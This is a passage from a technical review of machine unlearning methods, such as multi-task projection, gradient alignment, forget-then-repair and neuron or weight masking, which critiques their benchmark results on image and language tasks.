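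*Interference-Aware Multi-Task Unlearning* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) applied projection to networks that perform several tasks on the same image. One network labelled the objects in photographs of rooms, estimated depth and predicted which way each surface faced. Full-task removal deletes an image's labels for every task, while partial-task removal deletes its labels for only one. Partial-task removal might be needed if a company had to stop using a photograph to identify people but could still use it to recognise actions.

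The researchers distinguish task-level interference, which damages other tasks on the forgotten images, from instance-level interference, which damages the removed task on other images. They did not study removing a whole task, so the network should still be able to label objects in new photographs even after partial-task removal.

Their method works as follows:

1. Freeze each original weight matrix W and train a small correction, giving W + BAᵀ. The correction has rank 16, so it can change the matrix in at most 16 independent directions.
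2. Assign each task a subspace of those 16 dimensions and project its gradients onto it. A penalty discourages the subspaces from overlapping.
3. Compute separate retain gradients for the removed task on other images, for other tasks on the forgotten images, and for other tasks on other images. Project the forgetting gradient away from each in turn.
4. Update A ← A − η₁g_r + η₂(projected g_f), and B in the same way.

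The g_r term is ordinary training on retained data, so the method also repairs damage. Unless the retain gradients are perpendicular to one another, projecting against them one at a time guarantees only that the result is perpendicular to the last one.

At a minimum of the retain loss, g_r is zero, so projection has nothing to remove and only the curvature H matters. Huang and colleagues show that the least damaging update for a given amount of forgetting is then proportional to H⁻¹g_f. If g_f = (1, 1) and H is diagonal with entries 4 and 0.5, following g_f does about 2.5 times as much damage as this update. The result explains a weakness of projection, but their method doesn't correct it because it doesn't estimate H.

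### Gains on tasks that share images

The main measure is the Unlearning Impact Score:

UIS = average over tasks of Σ |score − reference| / reference

UIS sums a model's deviations from a reference model on four measures: performance on the retained, forgotten and new images, and the success of an attack that guesses whether an image was in the training data. The reference is the retrained model for removed tasks and the original model for kept ones. A UIS of 22% means the deviations average 5.5% per measure.

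Compared with the best rival in each setting, the method reduced the UIS by 30.3% for full-task removal and 52.9% for partial-task removal, averaged over two datasets. On the room photographs, for example, the UIS fell from 28.6% to 22.0% for full-task removal and from 24.6% to 13.4% for partial-task removal. But the score combines too much forgetting, too little forgetting and damage to kept tasks, so the separate results are more informative. The table shows percentage accuracy on the forgotten images after the researchers removed the images' object labels. SCRUB trains the network to match its original outputs on retained data and diverge from them on the forget set. OrthoGrad is another projection method.

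| Model | Object labels (removed) | Depth (kept) | Surface direction (kept) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before removal | 93.4 | 86.0 | 67.4 |
| SCRUB | 75.1 | 82.2 | 57.2 |
| OrthoGrad | 72.4 | 82.3 | 59.2 |
| Huang and colleagues | 75.2 | 87.0 | 63.2 |

The retrained model scored 76.4% on the removed labels. The new method did better than SCRUB on both kept tasks at almost the same level of forgetting. In the paper's ablation results, its score on the removed labels in this setting is 79.7% instead of 75.2%, which would mean somewhat weaker forgetting. However, the new method also had an advantage when the researchers removed depth labels, where it forgot more than gradient ascent with retain data (71.3% against 75.7% on depth) and still did better on surface direction (63.1% against 59.7%).

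These tasks are close in that they share images and parameters. All methods received the same sample of retained data, including the kept tasks' labels for the forgotten images. The results are averages over ten runs with different forget sets, apparently all starting from one original model for each dataset and architecture.

The ablations suggest that retain data matters more than separate subspaces. Without separate subspaces, the UIS for removing object labels rose from 16.0% to 20.5%. Without retained examples of the removed task, it rose to 76.6%, and accuracy at labelling objects in retained images fell to 28%. No ablation dropped only the projection away from retain gradients while keeping the ordinary retain training, so the projection's contribution is unknown.

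### Aligning gradients

Projection discards a conflict between gradients each time it occurs. Patel and Qiu (2025), in *Learning to Unlearn while Retaining*, instead try to move the model to parameter values where the two aims conflict less. Their method takes a trial step on the retain data, computes the forgetting loss there, and then updates the original parameters. If R is the retain loss and U is the forgetting loss (here the negative of the ordinary loss on the forget set), it minimises

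R(θ) + U(θ − α∇R(θ)) ≈ R(θ) + U(θ) − α(∇R · ∇U)

The approximation is a first-order expansion in α, the size of the trial step. The last term rewards parameter values where a step that lowers one loss also lowers the other. A trial step of 0.01 worked best in the tests, and much larger steps made training unstable.

The paper tests its method by deleting random photographs from CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, and whole identities from a set of celebrity faces. The score is the average difference, across four measures, from a model retrained without the deleted data, so lower is better. With a random tenth of CIFAR-100 deleted, the method scored 3.96 points, barely better than the 4.11 for SHs, which projects gradients explicitly. With half of CIFAR-10 deleted, SalUn did better (2.18 against 2.62), although the paper describes its own method as consistently best at that level.

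The result on faces is stronger. After a tenth of the identities were removed, neither the new method nor SalUn recognised any of the forgotten photographs, but accuracy on new photographs of the other people was 86.6% for the new method and 78.4% for SalUn, compared with 87.0% for retraining. Patel and Qiu averaged these results over all the remaining people and did not report separate results for those who most resembled the forgotten ones, so the experiment doesn't test whether the new method protects close neighbours. They report ten trials, but not whether each began with a newly trained network.

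According to the longer version of *Learning to Unlearn while Retaining* (2025), the image experiments also pruned the networks, using the same settings as SHs, so alignment may not account for all of the improvement. The small advantage over SHs on CIFAR-100 may be a fairer estimate of what alignment adds there.

### Forgetting first and repairing later

*Machine Unlearning Under Retain-Forget Entanglement* (Cheng, Li and colleagues, 2026) divides the retain set into examples close to the forget set and examples distant from it. The method first makes the model forget while protecting its performance only on the distant examples, then repairs the damage to its performance on the close ones.

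Let F, C and D be the losses on the forget set, the close data and the distant data, and let D₀ be the distant loss at the start. The forgetting stage minimises

−F + λ(D − D₀) + (μ/2)(D − D₀)²

After each step, λ increases by μ(D − D₀), where D is the distant loss and D₀ is its starting value. With μ = 10, a distant loss 0.02 above its starting value raises λ by 0.2 per step, so the penalty keeps growing until the loss returns to that value. The developer therefore doesn't have to choose a fixed balance between forgetting and retention.

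The repair stage lowers the loss on the close data, but only in directions that should leave the other losses alone:

θ ← θ − η(∇C − projection of ∇C onto the span of ∇F and ∇D)

Here projection limits the repair step instead of the forgetting step. Cheng and colleagues found that this was not enough, because the model can relearn some forgotten examples while the average forget loss stays constant. For example, if four examples each have a loss of 5, and two fall to 0 while two rise to 10, the average is still 5 but the model has relearned half of them.

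They therefore replace F in the repair stage with

(1 − a)F + aW²

W is the Wasserstein distance between the forget losses before repair and the current ones, so W² is the average squared difference between the two sorted lists. In the example, every loss has moved by 5, so W² = 25. With a = 0.5, as in the paper's experiments, the new quantity rises from 2.5 to 15, while F alone does not change.

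The researchers also prove an upper limit on the share of forgotten examples that the model can recognise after repair. With 20 classes, a = 0.5 and a change of 0.1 in the combined quantity, the limit is about 4% if every forgotten example had a loss of at least 10 before repair. If the minimum loss was 5, the limit is 52%, so the guarantee is useful only after very thorough forgetting.

### Results on subclasses and toxic language

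In the main experiment, a network sorted CIFAR-100 photographs into 20 broad categories, one of which was fish. It had to stop recognising aquarium fish as fish while still recognising the other four kinds. The table shows test accuracy in percent. SalUn mainly changes the parameters that matter most for the forget set, DELETE trains on modified versions of the original outputs, and GDR adjusts conflicting gradients.

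| Method | Aquarium fish | Other fish | Everything else |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before removal | 90.0 | 80.0 | 85.3 |
| SCRUB | 7.0 | 54.8 | 75.4 |
| SalUn | 3.0 | 34.9 | 71.8 |
| DELETE | 0.7 | 2.8 | 82.1 |
| GDR | 8.7 | 22.3 | 79.9 |
| Cheng and colleagues | 2.3 | 78.2 | 81.1 |

The new method forgot more than SalUn and recognised more than twice as many of the other fish, so weaker forgetting can't explain why it retained them better. DELETE did slightly better on the distant categories but recognised almost no fish of any kind. GDR's poor result shows that handling gradient conflicts may not protect close examples if they make up only a small part of the retain set, as they did here (4 of 99 subclasses).

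The new method had an advantage, however, because it used information about which examples were close. Its repair batches contained 128 close examples and 512 distant ones, so the share of close examples was about five times the natural one. A fairer comparison would give SCRUB and GDR the same mixture.

Protecting the close fish during the forgetting stage as well gave an accuracy of 5.0% on aquarium fish and 72.8% on the others. This is worse than forgetting first, but much better than SCRUB on the other fish, so staging probably accounts for only part of the gain. When bees were removed from the insect category, adding the Wasserstein term reduced accuracy on bees from 16.3% to 6.3%, but also reduced accuracy on other insects from 86.7% to 80.9%.

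The advantage over SCRUB depended on the network. A vision transformer given the same fish task scored 3.0% on aquarium fish and 89.6% on other fish after SCRUB, compared with 0.7% and 89.5% after the new method. Another transformer, made to forget dogs but keep other mammals in Tiny ImageNet, did better with the new method, scoring 3.1% on dogs and 91.3% on other mammals, compared with 7.2% and 82.0% after SCRUB.

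For language, the researchers used ToxiGen, a collection of toxic and harmless sentences about social groups. They trained a classifier with toxic sentences about LGBTQ people wrongly labelled as harmless, then tried to remove the effect of those labels. The classifier also had to keep recognising harmless sentences about the same group. On test sentences, the new method reduced agreement with the wrong labels from 78.1% to 14.3%, with 85.9% accuracy on the harmless sentences. GDR scored 19.8% and 83.9%, but its results varied by more than 5 points between runs, so the difference is weak evidence that the new method is better. On the training sentences, retraining did better than the new method on both measures.

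Cheng and colleagues tried to make the network recognize as little of the forget set as possible. A network retrained without aquarium fish still identified 38.4% of the deleted photographs as fish, while their method reduced this to zero. Their aim makes the method less suitable for deleting data. Local Teacher Distillation instead aims to match the retrained network's result.

Each experiment started from one original model and used three seeds for removal. The method doesn't need perfect knowledge of which examples are close. When the researchers wrongly assigned a fifth of the close examples to the distant set, accuracy on other fish was still 77.3%. But the method lets accuracy on close data fall during the forgetting stage and then repairs it, so it would score much worse on peak damage. A developer would also have to complete the repair before using the model.

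### Choosing neurons

Some methods limit damage by changing only parameters that seem important to the forget set. Agarwal, Pamnani and Hakkani-Tur (2025), in *SIMU*, select neurons in a language model's feed-forward blocks. For each neuron, they raise its activation from zero to its usual value b in m equal steps and calculate

score = (1/m) · Σ b · (slope of the loss with respect to the activation)

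The sum covers all steps and all forget-set examples. For one example, the sum over steps approximates the change in loss from switching the neuron on. The method selects neurons whose score exceeds a set fraction of the highest score in their layer. As printed, the formula gives a negative score to a neuron that helps the model produce the answer to be forgotten, because such a neuron lowers the loss, so the method presumably uses the opposite sign.

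Let M be 1 for selected neurons and 0 for the others. The feed-forward update is

θ_new = M · θ_proposed + (1 − M) · θ_old

The proposed update comes from gradient ascent with retain data. The optimizer scales each parameter's step by an estimate of its curvature and limits the size of the step. The attention layers remain fully trainable, so the selection restricts only part of the network.

The table compares SIMU with the same kind of curvature-scaled training without neuron selection. TOFU scores are the percentage of exact matches, and LUME scores measure knowledge of invented stories, invented personal details and real documents.

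| Model and benchmark | Forget set: all neurons | Forget set: SIMU | Retain set: all neurons | Retain set: SIMU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B, TOFU | 10.3 | 20.0 | 72.3 | 78.0 |
| OLMo 1B, TOFU | 22.8 | 10.3 | 78.0 | 75.5 |
| Llama 2 7B, LUME | 0 | 0 | 62.1 | 71.5 |
| OLMo 1B, LUME | 0 | 0 | 85.0 | 85.4 |

On TOFU, whichever method removed more knowledge also retained less, so these results could be points on the same trade-off curve. The Llama result on LUME is more promising, because SIMU retained 9 points more knowledge when both methods removed all the measured knowledge. Most of that gain came from personal details, while knowledge of the retained stories fell from 55.0% to 47.3%.

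Every method trained on the retained examples, which resemble the forgotten ones in both benchmarks. Agarwal and colleagues don't report repeated runs or comparisons at equal levels of forgetting. SIMU updated about 1% of the feed-forward neurons in Llama but 70% to 90% in OLMo, which may explain the smaller gain for OLMo on LUME. Updating the same number of randomly chosen neurons would show whether the choice of neurons matters or whether changing fewer of them is enough.

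### Neurons shared by both sets

Agarwal and colleagues used OLMo and the LUME benchmark to test whether leaving shared neurons unchanged protects retained knowledge, as it should if those neurons cause interference. Updating only the neurons important to the forget set but not the retain set gave worse scores, both on retained knowledge and overall, than also updating the neurons important to both.

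One possible explanation is that freezing a neuron also prevents training on the retain data from repairing it. The attention layers still change, so a frozen shared neuron may receive different inputs and be unable to adjust. Shared neurons may also hold much of the knowledge to be removed, so freezing them could force larger changes elsewhere.

The researchers describe the difference as "not quite significant". The mask that excluded shared neurons was also much smaller, with 1,768 neurons compared with 14,968 in the mask that included them. In a separate test, masks with fewer neurons generally retained more, so size alone doesn't obviously explain the result. But that test didn't compare equal numbers of shared and unshared neurons. The result is a reason to doubt that sparing shared neurons always helps, but it isn't enough to recommend changing them.

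### Choosing weights at every step

Sondej, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Robust LLM Unlearning with MUDMAN*, make the selection separately for each weight at every step. Let u be the gradient of the unlearning loss and r a running average of retain gradients. Their rule, Disruption Masking, is

update for weight i = uᵢ if uᵢ and rᵢ have the same sign, and 0 otherwise

Every permitted change should therefore also lower the retain loss, at least for small steps. If u = (−3, 2) and r = (1, 1), the rule keeps only (0, 2). In the earlier projection example, gradient ascent gives u = (−3, −1), so the rule blocks the whole step, while projection would still allow some forgetting. In a large network, with many more weights, some signs will agree even for similar tasks, but the rule may allow little forgetting when the gradients are closely aligned.

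The full method also trains a copy of the model on the forget set and computes u from that copy. The researchers suspect that this training reactivates dormant knowledge, so that it shows up in the gradient. They scale u to a constant length and change only the first layer of each feed-forward block.

The experiments removed either Python programming or molecular biology from three language models with 14 million to about a billion parameters. Hyperparameter searches excluded any setting that raised the retain loss by more than 0.05. The remaining settings were compared by how much stayed forgotten after a fixed amount of retraining on the forget set. The method did 40% better than an adapted version of TAR, mostly because of Disruption Masking.

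This comparison is better than most because it limits the damage to retained performance and also tests whether forgetting lasts. But the retained text was Wikipedia in the Python experiment and the rest of a large general collection in the biology one, so most of it was not closely related to what was removed. In the test of hazardous biology questions, the researchers instead allowed a drop of at most one point on MMLU, after excluding its biology and health questions, where scores were most likely to drop. The error bars also come from trials within a single search on one original model.

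### Which gains survive

| Method | Close kept task tested | Close retain data used | Original models | Forgetting matched |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Huang and colleagues | Yes | Yes, for all methods | Apparently one per setting | Roughly, in some comparisons |
| Patel and Qiu | No separate score | Only within general retain data | Unclear | On faces, where forgetting was complete |
| Cheng and colleagues | Yes | Yes, with extra weight | One per setting | No, but the method often forgot more |
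| Agarwal and colleagues | Yes | Yes | Apparently one per setting | Only at zero measured knowledge on LUME |
| Sondej and colleagues | Mostly no | No special close set | One per language model | Retention limited instead |

The best-supported way to limit interference is to train on retain data closely related to the removed task and give that data enough weight. The two-stage method preserved performance on other fish and mammals while forgetting more than most rival methods, and the multi-task method got much worse without retained examples of the removed task. The football-field experiment and the matched requests used against over-refusal support the same conclusion. To use this remedy, a developer must know which related abilities are at risk and have examples of them.

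Projection with separate task subspaces also seems to help when several tasks share the same images, though the experiments don't isolate the effect of projection. Gradient alignment improved average retention on faces for the same amount of forgetting, and Disruption Masking improved lasting removal under a limit on general damage. Neither result shows that the method better protects a closely related task. The evidence for SIMU is too mixed to conclude that choosing neurons by their importance reduces interference.

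It is also unknown whether these gains depend on how entangled the tasks are in the original model, because none of the experiments compared models with different training histories. Researchers could test this easily with the copy-task models. They could apply projection and Disruption Masking to refusal training in both the balanced and imbalanced models, with the same 10% of kept-task examples, and record peak over-refusal once each model refuses a set share of the removed task. If the methods work by reducing conflict between tasks, they should help the balanced models most, though they may also make those models slower to learn to refuse.
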